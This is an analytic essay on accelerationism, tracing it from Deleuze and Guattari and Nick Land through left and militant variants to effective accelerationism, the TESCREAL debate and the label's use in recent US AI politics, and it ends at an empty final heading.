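# Accelerationism and the Strategies of Technology Entrepreneurs

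## What accelerationism holds

Accelerationism is a family of political ideas whose adherents hold that capitalism set off an enormous growth in technical power, and that this growth should be sped up, with or without capitalism. They disagree on most other points, including whether human beings have a place in the result. The ideas took shape in French philosophy after 1968 and among a small group of English academics in the 1990s, and for a long time few people outside universities had heard of them. Since 2022 the word has reached a larger public through effective accelerationism, an online movement that advocates developing AI as fast as possible and is popular with some technology investors.

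The ideas behind accelerationism are older than its name. Roger Zelazny used the word in his 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*, but the British theorist Benjamin Noys made it a term of political theory in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), where he meant it as a criticism. Writers on the left then adopted it as the name of their own programme, as David Cunningham describes in *A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay on the first books about the subject.

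### "Accelerate the process"

Later accelerationists quote one passage of *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, more than any other. Writing after the failed uprising of French students and workers in May 1968, they ask which path is still open to a revolutionary. The Marxist economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari compare this advice with the economics of fascism and raise the opposite possibility of going further "in the movement of the market, of decoding and deterritorialization". They add that the movement has perhaps not gone nearly far enough. They take the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche, who in a notebook fragment had recommended speeding up the levelling of European man.

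"Deterritorialization" is the loosening of a territory, which here means any settled arrangement that fixes what people and things are for. In a village, for example, custom might decide who farms which strip of land, whom a daughter marries and what the carpenter charges. Markets loosen such arrangements. Once the land has a price, a stranger can buy it, and once labour has a wage, the farmer's son can sell his in the city. People, goods and desires leave their settled places and begin to circulate. "Decoding" is the same loosening applied to meaning, as when a meal stops being a family ritual and becomes one of many things on sale.

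Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism did this more thoroughly than any earlier society. They thought it also did the reverse at the same time, rebuilding old fixed structures in artificial form, which they called reterritorialization. A government that frees markets while preaching Victorian family values is doing both.

Steven Shaviro (2015), in *No Speed Limit*, thinks that readers have stretched the passage well beyond its intended meaning. It was partly a provocation aimed at Amin. Three years later the Khmer Rouge cut Cambodia off from the world market, with calamitous results. This gives the worry about withdrawal some substance, though Shaviro is careful not to blame Amin for what happened. He adds that market reforms in poor countries from the 1980s on also brought stagnation and misery. The famous lines consist mostly of questions and a "perhaps", so they give only weak support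 to the ideas later built on them.

### Nick Land's runaway loop

Nick Land, born in 1962, taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes a talk called "Meltdown" that he gave in the spring of 1994, when he had a cult following. The talk's best-known line, which d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." In 1995, Land and the cyberfeminist Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick.

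Land later stated the argument behind that line in a more orderly way, mainly in two texts. *Teleoplexy* is a chapter in the anthology *#Accelerate* (2014), edited by Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian. *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) is an essay reprinted on the blog Obsolete Capitalism.

Accelerationism begins with cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat uses negative feedback, correcting a room's temperature whenever it drifts from the set point. Positive feedback amplifies the drift, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Land identifies negative feedback with Deleuze and Guattari's territories and positive feedback with deterritorialization, which he says is the only thing accelerationism has ever really been about.

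He then applies the scheme to history. Land's 2017 essay describes modernity as a circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". A weaver who sells more cloth can pay for better looms, which make cheaper cloth, which finds more buyers. To argue that commerce and industry cannot be separated, Land draws on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who explained capital as a roundabout way of producing things. A fisherman who spends a week making a net eats less now in order to catch more later, so his saving and his toolmaking are the same act. Land concludes that technology and economics differ only formally, and he calls the single process he sees behind both "techonomic". Much of his later quarrel with the left depends on this conclusion.

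Such a process has no goal outside itself. "It grows in order to grow," Land writes. Moralists have complained for centuries that modern society turns means into ends, so that people serve the tools that should serve them. Land accepts this description almost word for word but does not share their objection.

Land treats politics as a brake on acceleration. In his chapter for Mackay and Avanessian, he predicts that the usual business of modern government will be the "controlled explosion", commonly called regulation. He classes central banking, social justice and the balance of power as compensation, the engineering term for pushing a system back towards equilibrium. Elsewhere he finds it comical that the left passes off building this brake as progress. He expects the brake to fail because deliberation takes time and acceleration keeps shortening the time available. He thinks it is already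 too late by the time the public begins to discuss the matter.

Land supposes that prices will steer capital towards whatever enlarges the process's capacity, beginning with automation, then machines that copy and improve themselves, and finally an "intelligence explosion", in which machine intelligence far outstrips human intelligence. In his view, mankind is the "temporary host" of the process, "not its master". The journal article *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* traces this picture of capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity back to Land's reading of Kant and of Deleuze and Guattari. In *The no-human future* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Le finds a wish to puncture human narcissism throughout Land's career. Around 1988 Land expected a revolt against capitalism to do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better.

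This may not amount to advice. Land writes that the point of analysing capitalism "is to do more of it", yet he describes a process that needs nobody's consent. Some of his younger followers, the "unconditional" accelerationists, dropped the advice and held that nothing can or should be done about acceleration. A reader could also accept every step of the forecast without wanting the loop to run faster, and many people who worry about AI are horrified by the prospect.

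### The state as a company

After the 2008 financial crisis, Land came to think that the form of government mattered, though it hardly should if capital needs no help. Le argues that the bank rescues showed Land that a state could slow capitalism much more effectively than he had assumed. Others attribute the change to the collapse of the first internet boom, or to his life in Shanghai and his admiration for Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew, the founding leader of modern Singapore.

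Nick Land's long essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) became a central text of neoreaction, a movement of writers who regard democracy as a mistake. Yuk Hui, in *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, names the movement's two main representatives as Land and Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and start-up founder who wrote as Mencius Moldbug.

Land takes his case against democracy largely from the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. In this argument, a king owns his country and so has some reason to look after it, while an elected politician holds office for only a few years and has an incentive to use up whatever he would otherwise leave to his opponents. Politicians must bribe voters, who learn the same habit. Democracy thus trains society to prefer the present to the future, and nobody has a political interest in the slow technical improvements on which progress depends. Land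 reports that libertarians have stopped trying to win this argument through elections. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and describes a shift from "voice", meaning political participation, to "exit", meaning leaving.

Land presents Yarvin's neocameralism as the alternative. Under it, the state becomes a business that owns a country. Its owners hold tradable shares, each with one vote, and elect a board that hires and dismisses the managers, including the chief executive. Residents are customers who pay taxes as a kind of rent. They may move elsewhere if the service is poor, but they have no say in how the firm runs. Land sums this up as "No voice, free exit." Yarvin's closest historical examples are the Prussia of Frederick the Great and, more recently, Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai.

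Le argues that Yarvin's plan appeals to Land because a company-state could back long-term innovation without facing short-sighted voters every few years. This links the plan to accelerationism, but only loosely. Yarvin promises safety, order and good service, and he could promise the same if technology changed slowly. Someone could want a country run by a chief executive without believing in Land's loop, or believe in the loop and be content with democracy.

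### Capitalism as the brake

The financial crisis pushed others in the opposite direction. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek wrote *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) for a left that they thought had become timid and retreated into local projects, marches and assemblies. They credit Land with understanding capitalism's restlessness better than anyone, but accuse him of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalist societies move quickly but only within fixed limits, because whatever happens must yield a profit. Acceleration in their sense is "navigational", meaning that it includes steering.

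Williams and Srnicek's central claim is that capitalism once drove technology forward but has begun to hold it back. They point to patent wars, companies that lock up ideas, and consumers who get small improvements to the same gadgets where an earlier generation expected space travel. They recall that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, and that work has instead spread into every part of life. They also return to Deleuze and Guattari's point about reterritorialization, the half of the theory that Land had dropped, and argue that capitalism restores what it dissolves.

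Williams and Srnicek want to use existing logistics networks, economic models and data analysis, rather than smash them, as a "springboard" to a society after capitalism, under some form of planning. Their favourite precedent is Project Cybersyn, which tried to manage the economy of Salvador Allende's Chile with the help of computers. They concede that it failed, as did similar Soviet experiments, and blame the political and technical limits of the day. For the medium term they call for building new institutions to develop ideas, bringing the media under popular control and rebuilding working-class power. They argue that the left needs technology to win social conflicts, which technology will not dissolve by itself. Unlike Land, who treats humanity as a host, they define democracy by its goal of "collective self-mastery", though they would allow a good deal of secrecy and command in pursuing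 it.

Cunningham observes that the two generations of accelerationists rely on different texts by Marx. Those of the 1970s drew on the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, in which capitalism melts everything solid into air. Williams and Srnicek draw on a preface from 1859, in which Marx describes a stage when property relations become fetters on the productive forces they once developed.

Land answers in the 2017 essay that the line between capitalism and technological acceleration is "wholly artificial", and he told *The Guardian* that year that separating the two was "a deep theoretical error". He argues that anything that could reliably feed acceleration would be capital. This is a weak refutation because it is true by definition. If a planned economy one day accelerated technology faster than any market, Land would have to call the planned economy capital. Whether technology can speed up without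 private investment and competition is a historical question, and the manifesto's evidence on it is also weak, since its main examples are projects that its authors admit came to nothing.

Williams and Srnicek dropped the name "accelerationism" in their next book, *Inventing the Future*, which argued for automation, shorter working hours and a basic income. Land remarked that left-accelerationism had dissolved back into ordinary socialism. Cunningham, who writes from the left, makes a similar criticism, arguing that the important word in the manifesto is "repurposed" and that it remains unclear who would do the repurposing. Patricia Reed, a sympathetic contributor to the volume that Mackay and Avanessian edited, proposed "Reorientate" as a duller but more accurate title.

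### Three objections to Land

Noys, who had called Land's position "Deleuzian Thatcherism", developed his criticism in a second book, *Malign Velocities* (2014). Cunningham reports that its core concerns Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Accelerationists treat this barrier as something to burst through. Noys replies that capitalism works by running into its own barriers and breaking them, so pushing it past the next one helps it do what it does anyway. Johnson (2013), in *Dark Trajectories*, summarizes a companion essay in which Noys argues that Land's acceleration turns any would-be revolutionary into a cog in the capitalist machine.

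This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get past capitalism by going through it, but much less of one for Land, who agrees with it. He sees no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it, and he thinks going through it only leads "further in". He and Noys disagree about whether to regret this.

The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek objects that Land is "far too optimistic". He argues that Land treats the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence takes over from human intelligence, as the predetermined end of history, and so ignores other directions the same tendencies might take. Land's 2014 chapter contains a partial reply. In it he allows that states, corporations and research institutes may alter the path, that some of them might abort the singularity, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI", and that accelerationist research must be able to disconfirm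 its own expectation. His 2017 essay is much more confident and therefore more open to Žižek's objection.

Le raises an economic objection, in an article of 2018. Capitalists pursue profit, and one way to secure profit is to protect what they already own. A company with a fortune sunk in its present factories has reason to delay the machine that would make them worthless. Over the long run, Le argues, this leads firms to scale back investment, research and employment, and so capitalism impedes the very forces that were supposed to carry it to the singularity. (He also doubts that a superintelligence would see reality undistorted, as Land hopes, since it would think in categories of its own.)

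Land's natural defence is creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's name for the way new firms ruin old ones, since a company that stalls loses to one that does not. His theory also accounts for sluggish corporations. He says that they, like states, weaken the process in so far as they respond to anything other than the market, and he describes intellectual property as already in open crisis. But a firm that sits on a patent to protect its margins is responding to the market, so capitalism itself creates some of the obstacles, as Williams and Srnicek had said. Of the three objections, this one does the most damage to Land's position, because someone can accept nearly all his premises and still make it.

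### "The worse the better"

Many people know accelerationism as the idea of making things worse until the public revolts. Noys encouraged this reading when he described the desire to radicalize capitalism with the words "the worse the better". Commentators have applied the label in this sense to Žižek, who said in 2016 that he would vote for Donald Trump to shake up the American status quo.

Land expects no popular revolution and thinks that capital overturns societies more thoroughly than any rebel could. In their 2013 manifesto, Williams and Srnicek want less work and a better standard of living, and they criticize capitalism for failing to deliver them. It is therefore wrong to describe either position as hoping that worsening conditions will provoke a revolution, a view of accelerationism that Mackay and Avanessian dismiss as a caricature.

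The caricature of accelerationism as making capitalism worse until it collapses does have precedents. In 1848 Marx supported free trade because it "hastens the social revolution". The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard wrote in 1972 that capitalism would perish "through excess". Shaviro, who is sympathetic to accelerationism, describes its hope as worsening present conditions until they explode. The two editors have contradicted each other on this point. Avanessian has said that capitalism's contradictions must be met by aggravating them, while his co-editor has said that no accelerationist author ever proposed this. Recent history counts against the idea. Shaviro notes that after 2008 the rescued banks returned to the practices that had caused the crash, and that crises now seem to help the system renew itself.

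Neo-Nazis and other white supremacists use the word "accelerationism" for a strategy of murder and sabotage, known as militant accelerationism, that is meant to set off racial conflict, bring society down and make way for a white ethnostate. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 used the term in a section heading of his manifesto. In August 2024 the head of Australia's security agency listed "accelerationists" beside jihadists when he explained a higher terrorism alert. Le points out that the strategy is older than the label, and cites the American group the Order in the 1980s and the London nail bombings of 1999. The journalist Zack Beauchamp thinks the word probably reached white supremacists through the internet, where neoreaction and the alt-right came into contact. Militant accelerationists have no theory of markets or machines. They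 share Land's contempt for democracy but have hardly anything in common with the 2013 manifesto.

### Five claims

The texts yield five claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

1. The loop: markets and technology drive each other in a process that feeds on its own results.
2. The speeding up: this process, or the technological part of it, ought to go faster.
3. The harm done by brakes: whatever slows the process does serious damage, and a main task of politics is to remove it.
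4. The break with the present order: going faster leads to a different kind of society, and not merely to a richer version of the present one.
5. The dispensability of the human: the process does not exist for the sake of human beings, and the prospect of its leaving them behind is no argument against it.

| Claim | Deleuze and Guattari | Land | Williams and Srnicek | Militant accelerationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
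| The loop | In part: markets dissolve old arrangements and also rebuild them | Yes | In part: capitalism drove technology once and now stalls it | No |
| The speeding up | "Perhaps" | Yes | Yes, for technology | Only of social collapse |
| The harm done by brakes | In part: they reject withdrawal from the world market | Yes: regulation, welfare, democracy | Yes, but the brake is capitalism | No |
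| The break with the present order | Yes: revolution | Yes: the singularity | Yes: a society after capitalism | Yes: a white ethnostate |
| The dispensability of the human | No | Yes | No | No |

Only Land holds all five claims. Every version of accelerationism includes the break with the present order, so someone who wants rapid technical progress but expects elections, companies and families to carry on much as before, only wealthier, is not an accelerationist. The claims about speeding up and the harm done by brakes are much weaker signs of accelerationism. Many free-market economists believe that regulation costs more than it saves and that faster innovation would do people good, and they did not get these views from French philosophy. A techno-optimist, who sees technology as the main source of human progress, may hold both claims and still regard the claim that humans are dispensable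 as monstrous.

### Doctrine, policy and conduct

People use the word "accelerationist" in three different senses. In the doctrinal sense, an accelerationist holds the ideology, which includes at least the speeding up, the break with the present order, and some version of the loop that connects them. In the policy sense, an accelerationist favours fewer limits on technology or markets, for whatever reason. In the conduct sense, an accelerationist is anyone who builds fast.

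Shaviro writes that Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher and Deng Xiaoping put into practice the sort of accelerationism that Schumpeter and Land describe in theory. This is a fair description of their policies, since all three opened markets and removed restraints, but it would be absurd to say they held the doctrine. None of them thought of humanity as the temporary host of something else. Reagan and Thatcher wanted to strengthen the nation and the traditional family, and Deng wanted a strong China under the Communist Party.

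Conduct is the easiest of the three to observe but the hardest to interpret. A company may release products as quickly as it can because its founder has read Land and agrees with him. It may also do so because its investors expect a return, because a rival is about to release the same thing, or because its founder would prefer the whole industry to go slower but sees no way to bring that about alone.

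## How supporters and critics use the word

Benjamin Noys, who made accelerationism a term of political theory, defines it in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thought in order to reach a society after capitalism. He remarks that by this definition there seem to be very few accelerationists left. A month earlier, Chinasa Okolo had written in a *Science* editorial, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), that accelerationism was gaining ground in Silicon Valley. She was writing about people who want AI to develop without restraint, and most writers since 2023 have used the word for the same people. These writers disagree about whether it is a compliment, and they often switch between using it for a doctrine, a policy and a way of acting without saying so.

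### "Decels" and "doomers"

Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about the culture of the technology industry, defended the word in *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis in 2024. The article is about effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced in May 2022. Jezos admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. Asparouhova finds little doctrine in the movement and thinks it is clearer about what it opposes than what it wants. She is more curious about why it spread, since many of the technologists who took it up do not work on AI. The sympathizers she lists include Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Some of them added "e/acc" to their names online.

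Asparouhova explains effective accelerationism as a response to low morale in the technology industry. People in the industry thought they were well loved until the backlash that followed the 2016 US election, and they then went looking for a purpose. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it at the start, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Asparouhova compares this with earlier inventions, using the scholar Carlota Perez's history of technological revolutions, in which builders promote a technology for decades and the reckoning comes after a financial crash. With AI, she writes, some of the builders focused on its harms before anyone could point to any. Effective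 accelerationists found this disheartening and told their colleagues to build something.

Asparouhova is therefore defending an attitude, along with the word's policy sense of fewer limits and less deference to fear. Her evidence is what the founders and their followers post. One founder, who uses the name Bayeslord, demanded that people stop claiming e/acc opposes work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) and called "reliability engineering" valuable. She also puts the readers of Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin in a separate camp, which became neoreaction. If she is right, "e/acc" in someone's profile does not imply that they have read Land. The founders' reassurances deserve some caution, because people who want recruits have reason to sound moderate when critics are listening.

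People well outside the movement now use its names for its opponents. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. "Decel" is short for decelerationist. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres supposes that it is also a play on "incel", the online name for men who resent having no sexual partner. Asparouhova uses "decel" more broadly for passive and overcautious people, above all employees of the largest technology companies who chase promotions instead of trying to make history. In *Science*, Okolo uses "AI doomers" and "decelerationists", in quotation marks, for people who advocate AI safety and slow development.

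Many doomers favor faster progress on almost every technology except advanced AI. When someone asked on Twitter whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few similar dangers, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for some two decades, answered that the term for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, describes himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. In the policy sense, Shear is an accelerationist with one exception. Calling doomers like him "decels" treats their view of one technology as a view of all technology.

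By 2026 people were using the insult against business models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI before he joined OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". In a Chinese interview, Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), the legal scholar Zheng Ge recounts Ball's reasoning that free models reduce the leading laboratories' profits, which leaves them less to reinvest and delays the next generation of the strongest models. Ball added, half joking, that he was surprised to see self-described accelerationists cheering. The American researcher Nathan Lambert replied that open models slow one thing and speed up another. Zheng takes this to mean that the laboratories' profits grow more slowly while AI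 spreads faster through the economy.

Zheng takes a half-joking remark by one OpenAI employee as an admission that Silicon Valley wants to accelerate the return on capital. The remark is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the exchange does show that the word is ambiguous. Two people can both favour acceleration and want opposite policies if they have not agreed on what should go faster.

### An ideology behind the industry?

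Critics who write for scholarly readers tend to use the word in the doctrinal sense. Okolo defines AI accelerationism as the idea that AI should develop without restraint to drive radical social change. Her definition combines two of the five claims, the speeding up and the break with the present order, and she derives e/acc from the older political ideology. The views she attributes to adherents, such as that stagnation is a greater danger than uncontrolled progress, are close to what they publish. "Radical societal change" is the loosest part of the definition, because many people who call themselves e/acc look forward to cheap energy, cures and higher incomes, all of which could come without a break with the present order.

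In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend the charge from accelerationism's adherents to the whole field of AI. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which wants rich countries to give up growth as a goal, and their title refers to the danger of developing advanced AI in an economy that aims at endless growth. They write that accelerationist ideology is influencing AI development. They accurately summarize the ideology as holding that the way out of the troubles of capitalism and technology is through them, that everything good comes from growth, and that intelligence and energy should feed each other towards infinity. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto describes this loop between intelligence and energy in much the same way.

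Accelerationism's influence is harder to establish. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power behind leading AI models doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. Effective accelerationism did not exist until 2022, so it did not cause most of those doublings. O'Neill and colleagues also say that competition, profit and speed drive AI development, and these incentives would produce much the same haste without accelerationism. To show that the ideology matters, one would need to find a decision that the incentives do not explain. Their objection that accelerationism blindly trusts markets to steer technology holds whether or not it has influenced the industry.

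### The TESCREAL family

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru place accelerationism in a larger family of ideologies. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan, one of their critics, defines these terms in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology. Extropians want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and cosmists want nearly the same. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence within decades rather than centuries. Rationalists are a community that formed around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good, and longtermists hold that the effect of our actions on the distant future is one of the most important considerations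 in ethics.

The acronym TESCREAL is meant to explain why anyone tries to build AGI. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, opens its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* with that question. Torres and Gebru answer that these movements supplied the goal and that they descend from eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, starts from their account and summarizes the links: the movements inherit early eugenicists' ideas about IQ, most of their members share the dream of a superintelligence, and they expect utopia or apocalypse with little in between. On this account, fear of the apocalypse drives them to build a superintelligence before others do.

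Torres concludes that accelerationists and AI-safety advocates have closely related ideologies. The Truthdig article dates from the weeks after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back. The press had described the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. On a map of ideologies five feet square, Torres writes, accelerationists and AI-safety advocates would be an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased software and exploited workers.

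Torres bases the comparison on published texts. Both camps want a vast civilization spread through space, and neither insists that its inhabitants be biological. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Guillaume Verdon, the man behind Beff Jezos, both warn that technological stagnation could be deadly. The camps disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone, and therefore about whether governments should regulate it. Torres calls this a "family dispute". Torres's best evidence is that Yudkowsky, who now wants AI research stopped, founded an institute in 2000 whose original mission was "to accelerate toward artificial intelligence". Torres separates degrees of belief more carefully than many later writers, and declines to call Altman a full accelerationist because Altman had asked for regulation.

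Zheng makes a similar argument in the August 2026 interview. He traces accelerationism, the Dark Enlightenment and effective altruism to one root, although their followers quarrel in public. He thinks all three see technology as a force with its own momentum and politics as something that slows it down, and would leave decisions to a small elite because democratic deliberation takes too long. He calls them a secular form of belief in the end of the world. Torres groups these movements by the future they hope for, while Zheng groups them by who they think should choose it. His account fits Land and Yarvin, who say openly that they want to bypass democracy. It fits effective altruists much less well, because those who ask governments to regulate or halt AGI want politics to slow technology down. Zheng might answer that they want experts to design the restrictions, but people also want experts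 to design the rules for aircraft and medicines.

### What shared ancestry proves

Critics of Torres and Gebru first point out that the bundle groups together people who oppose each other. Brennan, writing in June 2024, concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises that most people would find odd: human minds are not unique, the future will become strange very quickly, and intelligences descended from ours should spread among the stars. Outsiders who do not know this will find their quarrel hard to follow. But Republicans and Democrats also share premises that would astonish a medieval peasant, such as choosing rulers by vote, and they remain separate parties. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to the deaths of people AI could have saved.

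How far apart the two men are depends on the question. Someone who thinks that AGI is a fantasy and that the urgent problem is software that discriminates against job applicants may fairly see them as very close together. But a legislator who has to vote on compulsory safety tests will find them on opposite sides, and a category that contains both does not help predict what either will say.

Brennan's more damaging point is that people do not adopt these beliefs as a set. An effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, but in Brennan's view Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the ideas holds them all. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left. In an essay they discussed on the Bungacast episode *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), they compare the TESCREAL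 account to a conspiracy theory and argue that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing, which Torres and Gebru ignore. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) uses a milder phrase, "distinct but overlapping communities", which keeps what is useful in the acronym without treating seven movements as one creed.

Showing that one idea descends from another proves even less than showing that the two overlap. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' online forum, applies Torres and Gebru's method to their own work, tracing their talk of utopia and apocalypse to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about a coming Christian golden age. That genealogy may be right, but it would not make Torres and Gebru theologians, any more than a eugenicist ancestor makes an effective altruist who buys malaria nets a eugenicist. *Robots are Racist*,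 a polemic in Pirate Wires, makes the opposite error. It accuses Gebru of lying when she describes men who have spent their careers warning about AGI as obsessed with building it. But the same man can do both a few years apart, as Yudkowsky did at his institute.

Torres still applies the label "TESCREAList" to individuals. Andreessen once applied it to himself. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) records that his Twitter profile for a time included the word, though beside "embracer of variance" it reads like a joke at the critics' expense. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has not applied the label to himself. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* profile of him under the heading "Dario Amodei Is a TESCREAList", which is Torres's interpretation and not the newspaper's. According to the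 profile, Amodei was enthusiastic in 2007 about Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, had ties to effective altruism and rationalism, and feared that the singularity might go wrong. Torres read the same book around 2006, came to embrace the singularity and later worked as Kurzweil's research assistant, but is now setting up an institute to oppose these ideas. Torres's own history shows that a person's reading and associations can explain where their ideas came from without showing what they believe now.

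In September 2026 the acronym also reached policy specialists. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, says that colleagues find it off-putting and suggests "the AI cult" instead. Her opening evidence is the investor prospectus of Musk's company SpaceX, which rests partly on the claim that AGI is near. She grants that this is sales talk but argues that it reflects real beliefs. However, a seller without those beliefs would also have reason to write the same prospectus.

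### From conduct to creed

An article in *Fortune* from the same month shows how easily an argument can move from what people do to what they believe. Chris Hyams, who used to run the job site Indeed, sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (an independent political fund) that supports limits on AI. Hyams (2026) wrote *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* just before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI at the White House. He starts with Andreessen's manifesto, in which Andreessen professes accelerationism by name and calls deaths that faster AI development would have prevented a form of murder. Hyams then says that Andreessen is not alone, and that the people who run the AI industry and Trump's government hold accelerationism as their main "article of faith".

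The loudest advocates of fast AI development have a financial stake in it. They warn that any slowdown would let China win, yet the administration has reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Hyams concludes from this that the talk of a race is a "self-serving con".

The facts give some reason to doubt that fear of China is the main motive, but no reason to think that the motive is faith. An investor who fears for the value of his shares will oppose regulation whether or not he believes that delay is murder, and the better the financial explanation works, the less need there is to explain his opposition by faith. Hyams combines the financial and religious explanations, but they are rival explanations of the same behaviour.

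His article also contains evidence against the creed. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and who said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. People who believe this and keep building it may feel trapped in a race, or think they will be more careful than other companies. They do not share Andreessen's confidence that AI will save lives if nobody slows it down.

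Hyams's case for regulation does not depend on the claim about faith, since reckless conduct is dangerous whatever its motive. But the claim matters for predicting how the industry will respond. Executives who hurry because their rivals do might welcome a rule that binds everyone, whereas those who believe that slowing technology does harm would fight it.

### The label in Washington

Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society had described the second Trump administration as accelerationist more than a year earlier, in June 2025. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) defines accelerationism as advancing forces that hasten the collapse of existing institutions, which is closer to the militant version than to anything in Andreessen's writing. Metcalf's evidence is mostly the administration's actions, including orders that cleared obstacles for the AI industry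 and the surveillance of immigrants. He gives most weight to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Musk cut federal agencies and began to replace civil servants with AI systems.

Metcalf explains this conduct by citing Land, Yarvin, Verdon and Andreessen, and he says the technology leaders around Trump appear to share an assumption that humanity is destined to live under AI rulers. But Andreessen contradicts this in a passage of his manifesto that Metcalf prints at the head of his article, where the "techno-capital machine" is pro-human and works for us. Metcalf also allows that Trump, who is said never to have used a computer, may not know what part he is playing. He therefore applies the word in its doctrinal sense only to the people near Trump.

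Henry Farrell's account of DOGE is more cautious and more useful. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, published in Programmable Mutter, he treats effective accelerationism as an important part of the ideas behind DOGE, but says that speculation about AGI is not solely to blame. He also describes how belief could shape conduct, since someone who thinks that civil servants exist to carry out the leader's programme, and who expects AGI soon, will easily conclude that AGI can carry it out instead.

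The policy sense fits the administration much better. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that allows the attorney general to sue states, or withhold federal money from them, if their AI laws go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, 2025). About four months later, Leicht's *Failing the Future* used "accelerationists" simply to mean the pro-technology camp in Washington. Leicht wants a better version of their politics and warned that they were losing ground and needed to moderate.

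Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 are difficult to reconcile with any doctrine. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two days later an X account linked to the Department of War declared that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", which Mathur (2026) treats as a sign of the times in *P(doom)*. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a campaign against people who warn about AI, which industry insiders promote and which has partly persuaded the White House. Yet in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said in the same speech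 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The condition about China suggests rivalry more than accelerationism, because someone who thinks slowing AI development does grave harm in itself has no reason to accept it once a competitor slows down too. 404 Media turned the movement's insult on the president in the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

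## What words, investments and advertising can show about belief

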